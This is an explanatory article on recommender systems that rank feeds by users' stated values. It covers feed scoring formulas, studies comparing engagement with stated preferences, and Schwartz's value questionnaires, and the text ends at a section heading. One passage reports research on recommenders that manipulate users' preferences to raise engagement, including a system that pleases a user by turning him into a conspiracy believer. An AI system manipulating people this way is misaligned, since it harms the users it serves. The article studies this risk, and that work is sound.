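# Filtering and recommending content by the values users state

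## What does it mean to recommend content by a person's stated values?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos, films or news articles, for a particular person. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. Social networks, streaming services, news sites and online shops depend on this software. Most of these systems order items by how likely the person is to engage with them, for example by clicking, liking, replying or watching to the end.

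A designer can also ask users directly, through a questionnaire, sliders, pairs of items to choose between, or an empty box for a description in their own words, and then let the answers affect which items appear and in what order. When the answers concern values, meaning broad standards of what matters to a person, such as caring, tradition or achievement, the feed follows the person's stated values. Where these answers can be used depends on how an ordinary feed is put together.

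### How a feed is made

Companies publish little about their recommenders, but the designs resemble one another. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) describe the common design in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing partly on their own work at several large platforms. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, a retrieval stage cuts the catalogue, which may hold billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Retrieval has to be fast, so it is rough. A slower model then scores each candidate for that person, and the highest-scoring items make up the feed. Many systems finish by re-ranking the selected items. This step compares the items with one another, so it can break up, say, six posts in a row about the same match.

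The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code that follows this plan. According to X's description (2026), the "For You" feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and a single model scores both. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 reading of that code, reports that the software selects 50 posts but shows only 35. Some visibility checks come after the ranking, so the extra posts can replace any that are removed.

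Most of the personalisation happens in the scoring. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the standard score of an item i for a user u as a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Each fₖ is a signal, typically the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item. Each wₖ is a weight that sets how much that signal counts. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the probability that a post breaks the rules.

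Suppose a platform ranks posts using two signals, likes with a weight of 1 and replies with a weight of 10, and has two posts about cycling to rank. One announces a free repair day for children's bicycles. The model predicts a 0.20 chance that the user will like it and a 0.005 chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.25. The other is a rider's account of breaking the local record on a steep climb. Its chances are 0.10 and 0.02, so it scores 0.30 and ranks first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. With both weights at 1, the repair day would rank first, by 0.205 to 0.12, so the order depends on how much weight the platform's engineers give to replies.

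Real formulas have more terms, and some of the weights are negative. According to *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023), Twitter's models at the time predicted, among other things, whether the user would reply, whether the post's author would respond to that reply, and whether the user would share the post or mark it "not interested". X made its current weights public in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. By Peter Mick's reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), the weights in early December were 0.708 for a like, 20 for a reply between two accounts that follow each other, and −55.72 for "not interested". X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action, so a one per cent chance that the user will dismiss a post cancels a 79 per cent chance of a like.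 In August the penalty had been −43.2. Such frequent changes are normal, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed of an earlier release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Engineers usually pick the weights by A/B tests, in which they give two groups of users different versions and compare, for instance, how often people in each group open the app.

All of these behaviours are engagement signals. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be poor. A reply earns the same points whether it expresses delight or fury. Platforms know this and have long added other signals. Bernstein and colleagues recount that Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and built models to demote those that people would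 click on but dislike. Such surveys reach a small fraction of users, and a model predicts how everyone else would have answered.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. The weighted sum relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. The two can conflict, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed on X tends to amplify posts that clash with users' stated values. The stated preference isn't necessarily the true one, though. Stray and colleagues warn that people click out of habit, but also that they give survey answers that make them look good.

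### Topics, preferences and values

The two cycling posts share a topic, but the one about the repair day expresses care for other people's children, and the one about the record expresses achievement. Muting the word "cycling" would hide both. Stray and colleagues give a similar example about football, in which one post may help friends organise a viewing party and so serve connection, while another reports injuries and so serves knowledge. Recommenders already sort items into thousands or even millions of topics, but no amount of sorting by topic separates posts like these.

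A preference can be about anything a person wants from a feed. A preference for short posts, for example, doesn't help a designer choose a film for the same person. Values are supposed to apply more widely. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) adopt the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values and his view that values hold across situations, while norms and attitudes tend to belong to particular contexts. If he is right, a person could state their values once and use them in many places. However, judging content by values takes more inference. Almost anybody can tell whether a post is about cycling, but deciding whether it expresses caring requires interpretation by a person or a system.

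A value can also affect a feed in several ways. Filtering makes a yes-or-no decision about each item and hides or removes those the person does not want. Ranking keeps every item and changes the order. A user can still find a wrongly ranked post by scrolling, but has no way of noticing that a wrongly filtered one is missing. Recommending is broader because it also includes choosing the candidates. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rank posts that X's For You feed has already supplied, so every post in their experiments had passed X's engagement model before any value was applied. Carroll and colleagues object to only reordering the candidates. They want the user's request to influence retrieval as well, because reordering cannot produce a thoughtful history video if the candidates include none.

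### Where the idea came from

The principle is older than social media. In the 1990s Batya Friedman and colleagues proposed value-sensitive design, a method that requires people to consider human values while they build a technical system. They defined a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a looser definition than Schwartz's. Later work applied the method to machine learning, mainly by involving the people affected by a system in its design.

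Stray and colleagues adopted the loose definition and asked which values matter for recommenders. They merged four earlier compilations, including a large BBC study of its users, and discussed the result at a workshop with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Their final list has about thirty entries under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety and societal values. Almost all the participants were based in the US, and the researchers don't claim that the list is universal. The list also mixes values that a post can express, such as care or tradition, with demands on the platform, such as privacy and accountability. A ranking formula has to keep the two apart, because the platform cannot meet those demands by moving posts up or down.

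Bernstein and colleagues argued in the same year that feeds already embed values, chiefly the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and that engineers could now embed others on purpose. Social scientists had spent decades turning vague ideas into measurement scales precise enough for different people to apply in the same way. An engineer could rewrite such a scale as instructions for a language model, check the model's ratings against human ones and use them to help rank the feed. Bernstein and colleagues were interested in societal values, such as less hostility between political parties, which raised the awkward question of who decides which values a platform promotes.

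One option is to let each user choose the values for their own feed, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues do in their system. This avoids giving a chief executive the choice, but it does nothing for people outside the feed. Stray and colleagues point out that a system devoted to individual well-being may still leave society worse off.

### From an answer to a feed

Systems that recommend by stated values differ considerably in how they work, but they share five steps. They ask the person what they value, store the answer as a profile, judge each item against the profile, combine that judgement with other signals, and let the person correct the result. The cycling posts can illustrate these steps with an invented user, Ines.

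Ines is tired of the quarrelling in her feed. The app shows her a slider for each value, from −1 for "less of this" to 1 for "more of this". She sets caring to 1, and achievement to 0.5 because she enjoys hearing about her friends' successes. She sets power, in the sense of dominating other people, to −1 and leaves everything else at 0.

Those numbers are her value profile, a record of how much weight she gives to each value. A natural-language profile instead describes a user's tastes in text that the user can read and edit. Numbers are convenient because they go straight into a formula, but text can express conditions that a single weight cannot. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who wants no political content after 8 pm.

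Most recent systems then use a large language model (LLM) to read the posts. An LLM is trained on text and can follow written instructions, so it can judge whether an item fits a description. Ines's app sends the LLM each post with a definition of each value, and the LLM rates each value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strong), the scale that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use. The app multiplies each rating by Ines's weight for that value and adds the results to get the match between the post and her profile. Reading billions of items this way for every new request would take far too much computation, so systems that work on a whole catalogue use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an item. Similar things have similar numbers, and comparing two lists takes only some quick arithmetic.

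Combining comes fourth. Carroll and colleagues keep the ordinary engagement score and add one term for the stated preference, with a weight of its own:

total = engagement score + w × match

They keep the engagement score because people state only a small part of what they want. For example, Ines's past behaviour shows that she likes jazz, but her slider settings don't. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead sort by the match alone, using X's original order only to break ties.

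In a third post, a rider mocks slow cyclists and tells them to keep off his road. All the numbers below are invented. The post has a 0.10 chance of a like and, because it is infuriating, a 0.05 chance of a reply, so its engagement score is 0.60.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Match | Engagement score | Total, w = 0.01 | Total, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair day | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
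| Climbing record | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mockery of slow riders | 0 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

With w at 0.01, the mockery still ranks first, and Ines might reasonably conclude that the sliders have no effect. The repair day overtakes it once w passes about 0.04, and by 0.1 the mockery ranks last. Her answers are the same throughout, so whoever sets w decides how much they affect the ranking. The platform normally sets it, although Carroll and colleagues note that it could easily let users set it too.

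The fifth step is correction, which has to deal with faults in both the user's profile and the LLM's ratings. A week later Ines's feed is full of appeals for money for sick pets. The LLM has rated them correctly, since they do express caring, but her profile is not specific enough. She can lower the slider or, if the app accepts text, write that she likes to see neighbours helping each other and does not want appeals. The LLM might also give a 5 for caring to a sarcastic post about how kind the council was to close the cycle path. No slider setting fixes that, because lowering caring also pushes down the sincere posts, so Ines needs some way to dispute the rating itself.

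Ines also needs to see what a correction will do. Stray and colleagues say that one thing limiting the use of controls is the unclear effect of a user's input. A user who asks for less football, for example, may not know how much less the system will show, or for how long. One design they cite highlights the items that will enter and leave the feed when the user changes a setting. With such a preview, Ines would see, before confirming the change, that lowering caring to 0.5 also puts the climbing record above the repair day, by 0.60 to 0.50.

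## Do people want what they click on or what they say they want?

Giving Ines's sliders a large weight makes sense only if her answers are a better guide than her clicks to what is good for her. Many economists would trust the clicks more, since people can say anything in a survey but have to spend time on what they read. The argument for trusting the answers starts from the common experience of doing more of something than one wanted to.

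### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of the refill, but the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

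Their model applies this to scrolling. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The platform can observe only how long the user stays. Its only aim is to benefit her, so commercial motives play no part in what goes wrong.

In this model, the reflective self opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile. Each item is worth v̄ to it on average, but viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it wants to stop, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can't always leave because the impulsive self reacts faster. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when one does, the user goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of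 the content.

On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive self then drags the session out by another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the reflective self W. Together these give:

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Suppose W is 1 and v̄ is 1.5, and the platform tries out different content:

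| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

As the content gets more moreish, the platform's engineers see sessions grow from 10 items to 15 and conclude that users are happier, but by then the benefit to the user has fallen to zero. If the content becomes one step more moreish, the user quits altogether, apparently without warning, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that, whatever the particular numbers, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. Yet the last row of the table also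 shows sessions of 15 items, and there the user gains more than she did at the start, so the engineers can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. A well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders posts by what the user has engaged with before, would have the same difficulty.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content can also be better. If the value of each item rises by 0.4 × p in the same example, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when the session lasts nearly 19 items and the benefit is zero. A platform that maximises engagement may therefore help its users at first and then harm them, while engagement rises throughout.

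The model explains how engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that people's reflective preferences are their real ones, and someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could fairly object. Asking people what they want would solve the problem only if they answered according to their reflective preferences.

### What people said about their own feeds

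Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used real Twitter feeds to compare what people click on with what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged which emotions its author expressed, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers then built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected.

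Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and readers felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. Among political tweets, these differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Tweets in the engagement feed also contained more hostility between political camps, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

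The result on satisfaction is more mixed. Participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. What people engaged with and what they said they wanted therefore differed mostly on political tweets. Still, all that prediction improved satisfaction only slightly, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform.

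The feed built from stated preferences contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics, so these differences don't seem to come from the readers' own biases. Participants liked the stated-preference feed better because their own ratings had selected its tweets. A working recommender would have to predict those ratings and would sometimes get them wrong. This part of the study was exploratory, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users.

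In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to rate the values expressed in posts from their feeds (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts a person followed matched the person's values moderately well, at 0.30. But when the researchers looked at which of those posts X's algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

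The feed learns from users' behaviour, and the posts they liked and shared over the following 24 hours tended to fit their values. For likes, the fit was 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. For shares it was 0.41 and 0.28, but for replies it was only −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply in order to argue, and X's formula has given replies far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. They haven't tested this by experiment, and the evidence on behaviour is limited to 961 likes, shares and replies from 149 people, with few replies among them. If they are right, a platform could close part of the gap between users' feeds and their values by giving replies less weight, without having to ask users what they value.

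### Better off, or only saying so?

None of this shows that people benefit when a system gives them what they say they want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then used the ratings to train models to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

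In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on their group, they received the article that one model predicted they would actually want most, the article that another model predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to pick tips on personal finance, while the actual model was more likely to pick a story about a celebrity's paternity scandal.

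When given an "actual" recommendation, 52 per cent of people chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent of those given an "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On seven-point scales, readers of the actual articles enjoyed them more (4.02 against 3.52). Readers of the ideal articles felt better off (3.91 against 3.20), were more likely to think their time well spent (4.26 against 3.87), and were a little more inclined to use the service again (3.48 against 3.30).

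This looks much like the model's two selves. But people also gave their "actual" preference in answer to a question, so the experiment compares two ways of asking at least as much as it compares what people say with what they do. Changing one word in the question produced a different recommender, and a designer has to choose that word. Participants also reported the benefits themselves, right after reading a single article. Someone who thinks they should read about pensions may feel obliged to say that it helped them.

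In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. They measured the quality of news sources independently of participants' opinions, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores outlets' reliability from 0 to 100, and counted outlets below 60 as untrustworthy. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

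In interviews, each participant then chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. These feeds put reliable sources near the top. They were less similar to a feed sorted by total engagement than random orderings were. The engagement feed was crude, though, because it ranked posts by overall popularity, regardless of who was reading.

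The study cannot show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people explain it, so they kept only those who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving that category one coin or none. Four of the 20 still produced feeds much like the engagement feed. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing eye-catching posts. Their difficulty suggests a reason to let software apply a stated value, since people can sincerely hold a value and still be bad at recognising it in a post.

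### The case for behaviour

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can distort what people say they want. People may also sincerely describe the reader they hope to become, then never open the long articles they asked for. Kim and colleagues had participants arrange feeds for invented people partly to get around this, since participants then didn't have to defend their own habits. But the results reflect what participants think another person should see, which may be more high-minded than what either would want when tired.

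People also answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. In *Expressive News Preferences*, Noh (2026) had 1,280 Americans choose among headlines about gun control. Those who did not expect to read the articles picked significantly more headlines that agreed with their own views. Noh interprets this as signalling identity. But imagining that their choices were public rather than private made no significant difference, so participants may have been signalling to themselves, or just choosing with less care. A user who knows that her answers will change her feed is more like the participants who expected to read what they chose.

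When people's stated preferences conflict with their behaviour, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. Trussler and Soroka's *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose negative news stories regardless of what they said they preferred. This could mean that people like bad news and won't admit it, or that bad news grabs attention they would rather give to something else. To decide between these explanations, researchers need another measure, such as how people feel afterwards or whether they come back.

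*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in platforms' experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so retention is better evidence of benefit than session length is. But it is still weak evidence, because the user in the table keeps returning until her benefit has fallen from 5 to 0. Her return shows only that a visit is worth something to her, and it may not show even that if people open apps out of habit.

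Behaviour also has practical advantages. Clicks arrive constantly and cover everything a person sees, while no one will answer a question about every post. If Ines takes up the saxophone on Monday, her clicks will reflect it by Tuesday, but her sliders won't change until she thinks to change them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) lists the quantity and quality of data among the main obstacles to using anything other than engagement. The paper came out of a workshop of 18 experts, most with experience of large platforms. Even so, according to Milli and colleagues, the experts agreed that including predicted survey answers in the ranking can improve retention.

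Answers and behaviour do not always conflict. MIT's *In online news, do mouse clicks speak louder than words?* (2023) describes a study that combined a large survey with a record of every news site the participants had visited in the previous month. The media preferences people reported generally matched what they read, but people who gave identical answers differed a good deal in their reading. This suggests that a recommender can use answers to set the general direction and behaviour to fill in the detail. Where the two conflict, especially over politics, the evidence gives some reason to weight answers more heavily than recommenders usually do now.

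### Would people see less of the other side?

In politics, following people's answers may also do harm. The stated-preference feed in Milli and colleagues' study was less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed, but about as much towards the other side. After reading its tweets, participants felt no better about their opponents than after reading the engagement feed.

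Part of this may come from the tweets that were available, since the researchers could only rearrange about twenty per person, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them. A reader might have welcomed a civil post from an opponent if there had been one. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets had the same score, and the researchers broke the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed matched participants' answers equally well and became much less hostile, and it did not show people more of their own side than the other feeds did.

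The form of the question may matter even more. Kim and colleagues' participants thought about a whole feed, and the values they discussed most were balance and accuracy. One deliberately placed Fox News next to CNN. Their feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did. This isn't a fair test, because the researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides and the feeds were for somebody else. But a person can want a balanced feed and still reject nearly every individual post from the other side. Asking users about each post will miss their wish for balance, which asking about their values might reveal.

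Engagement feeds are not necessarily balanced either. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter amplified like-minded accounts for users on the left. For the 51 far-left participants, it raised the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by about 22 per cent, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 43 per cent.

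The harm from a narrower feed is less certain than popular talk of echo chambers implies. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a field experiment in which researchers substantially cut the content people saw from like-minded sources. The participants did not become less polarised. This makes it less likely that moderately increasing such content would do great damage to anyone's opinions. However, an experiment on some of Facebook's users can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and publishers adapted.

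### When the feed changes the answer

A feed can also affect what a person values, and then the answers it relies on are partly its own product. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can therefore increase it by shifting users towards those preferences. In their simulations, such a recommender drove users' tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

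One proposed remedy is to estimate how users' tastes would have drifted if the recommender had picked items at random, and to penalise the recommender for departing from that drift. The penalised recommender avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement. However, the users were simulated, and the method would also penalise good influences, such as a feed that gradually taught someone to enjoy difficult music.

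Asking people for their values doesn't remove the problem, because the designer must still decide whether to follow their first answers or their latest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who hates conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he is shown at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. A system designed to please Bob as he is at each moment would score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him three conspiracy theories, which is better than it would do by leaving him alone. Bob is content with this result after his conversion, though it would have appalled him before.

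An alternative is to keep using Bob's first answers. That protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is a believer when he fills in the questionnaire, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They examined eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and each either rewarded some kind of unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often have to do nothing. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide whether a change in preferences should be prevented, since the same numbers can describe a welcome change. If Bob's rating of jazz went from −100 to +100, few people would want to prevent it.

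There is now some evidence of such influence outside simulations. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after the switch.

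A recommendation algorithm may already have influenced the preferences a user states, even if she turns it off first. The accounts she follows are not a neutral record of what she wants either, although researchers often use them as a baseline.

But these were opinions about current affairs. The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how much warmer they felt towards their own party than the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities. If values are as stable as Schwartz's theory holds, a feed that follows them should be harder to shift than one that follows opinions. The experiment could not test this, because it lasted only seven weeks and the researchers did not measure values. A platform could ask people about their values on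 the day they join, before its feed could influence them, but the longer it relied on those answers, the closer it would come to locking those values in.

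## Which questionnaires measure a person's values?

A platform that wants to ask people about their values when they join can use existing questionnaires. Psychologists have published lists of values since at least the 1930s, and the questionnaires researchers use most today are based on Schwartz's theory.

### Nineteen values on a circle

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, sets out his original list of ten values. He derived them from what every society has to deal with, namely people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the survival of the group. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the ten into 19 narrower ones, which fall into four groups:

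| Group | What its values emphasise | Values, in order around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests | Achievement, power over people, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Order, self-restraint, avoiding change | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
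| Self-transcendence | The interests of others | Protecting nature, equality and justice, tolerance, caring, dependability |

The order continues from one row to the next, and the last value, dependability, sits beside the first, independent thought, so the values form a circle. Pleasure, reputation and humility lie on the borders between groups. One action can easily serve two neighbouring values, as a parachute jump serves both stimulation and pleasure. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who defies an order puts independence above obeying rules. Schwartz and his co-authors compare the circle to a colour wheel, in which each value shades into the next. Researchers can divide it into 19 values, ten values or the four groups, depending on how much detail they need.

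Fine distinctions between values sometimes matter. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared more about society's security were much more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences. How much they cared about their personal security made no difference. A recommender that recorded a single weight for "security" would treat someone who cares about society's security the same as someone who cares about their own.

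### Rating portraits of other people

The standard way to measure all 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) test in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. It consists of 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value. For wealth, one person wants the power that money can bring, another wants to be rich, and the third wants to own things that show their wealth. Respondents mark how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A respondent's score for each value is the average of the three answers.

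People compare themselves with somebody else, in questions that never mention values. This is more familiar than rating abstract terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives, which an older questionnaire of Schwartz's required and which adolescents and people with less education found difficult. The scale has two options for "unlike me" and four for "like me" because most people regard most values as good. Most answers therefore fall on the "like me" side, where the extra options can separate them.

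### Why a 5 can mean less than a 4

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything and others hardly ever do. Here are two invented respondents, with only four values to keep the arithmetic short:

| Value | Marta's rating | Marta, centred | Tom's rating | Tom, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 6 | +0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Achievement | 6 | +0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Pleasure | 5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Tradition | 5 | −0.5 | 4 | +1 |
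| Average | 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Marta rates tradition higher than Tom does, by 5 to 4, but it is her lowest-rated value and his highest. Centring corrects for such differences in how people use the scale by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. In the full questionnaire, this is the average of all 57 answers.

Raw ratings would also distort Marta's own feed. Suppose the app multiplied them by an LLM's scores for each post and added up the results. A post about a village feast that scored 6 for both pleasure and tradition would get 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 60. A post that scored 6 for caring and 0 for everything else would get only 36, although Marta puts caring first. Because all her raw weights are positive, every value a post expresses raises its total. With centred weights, the feast post gets −6 and the caring post gets 3.

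Schwartz considers this correction essential because people act on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object to doing it routinely. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, they found that people with higher average ratings also tended to have a stronger sense of direction in life, with a correlation of 0.22. A person's average rating may therefore show how much values guide them, and centring discards it. Tom may care little about all four values rather than being a cautious rater. Yet centring makes his weight for tradition twice as large as any of Marta's because of one "moderately like me" answer. A designer could use his average to decide how much values should count in his feed, but would have to guess what the low average meant.

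A negative centred score is also easy to misread. It means only that a value matters less to people than most of their other values do. In the nine countries where Schwartz and his co-authors used the six-point scale, the average rating for protecting nature was 4.02, or "somewhat like me". The average over all the questions was 4.26, so nature's centred score was −0.24. A system that used this score as a weight would move posts about nature down people's feeds, even though they had said they were somewhat like a person who cares about nature.

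### Rating against ranking

Ranking avoids the problem of generous and cautious raters because nobody can put everything first. Milton Rokeach, a psychologist whose survey was popular before Schwartz's, had people order two lists of 18 values from most to least important. That takes more effort than rating, since people have to place each value among 17 others. Schwartz found the survey too long for general use and too abstract for people with little schooling. Rokeach's lists also left out tradition and power, a fault unrelated to ranking.

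In best–worst scaling, people pick the most and the least important value from each of several short lists. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, used 11 lists drawn from Schwartz's ten original values. A value's score is the number of times a person picks it as most important, minus the number of times they pick it as least important, divided by the number of times it appears. If a value appears six times, and someone picks it four times as most important and once as least important, it scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

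The researchers gave the best–worst scaling task to 404 people in Western Australia and had another 202 rate the values in Schwartz's older questionnaire. Four of the ten values tied in the ratings, each averaging 4.36 on a scale from −1 to 7. Best–worst scaling separated these four slightly, with scores from 0.06 to 0.18. It also matched the order of values in Schwartz's circle more closely, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.73 for the uncorrected ratings.

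However, much of this advantage disappears once the ratings are corrected for each person's average. Lee, Soutar and Louviere also asked how often people did twenty things, two for each value, and counted significant correlations between a value and behaviour that belonged to a *different* value. Raw ratings produced 86 of these, best–worst scores 28 and corrected ratings 20. The best–worst version of the survey took 12 minutes less on average, but it had 11 questions and the rating version had 57, so this doesn't show that choosing is quicker than rating.

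Like centred ratings, best–worst scores don't measure how much a person cares about the values overall. Every list adds one "most" and one "least", so if all the values appear equally often, a person's scores always add up to zero. Someone who cares strongly about all ten values and someone who is indifferent to them can have identical scores. This matters less for ordering one person's feed than it does in psychology, because posts are ranked only against other posts in the same feed.

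A questionnaire can also ask people to choose between two values at a time, as Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues did in *On the relative importance of personal values*. With 19 values there are 171 pairs, far too many for a sign-up page unless the software picks its questions based on earlier answers.

### How far to trust the scores

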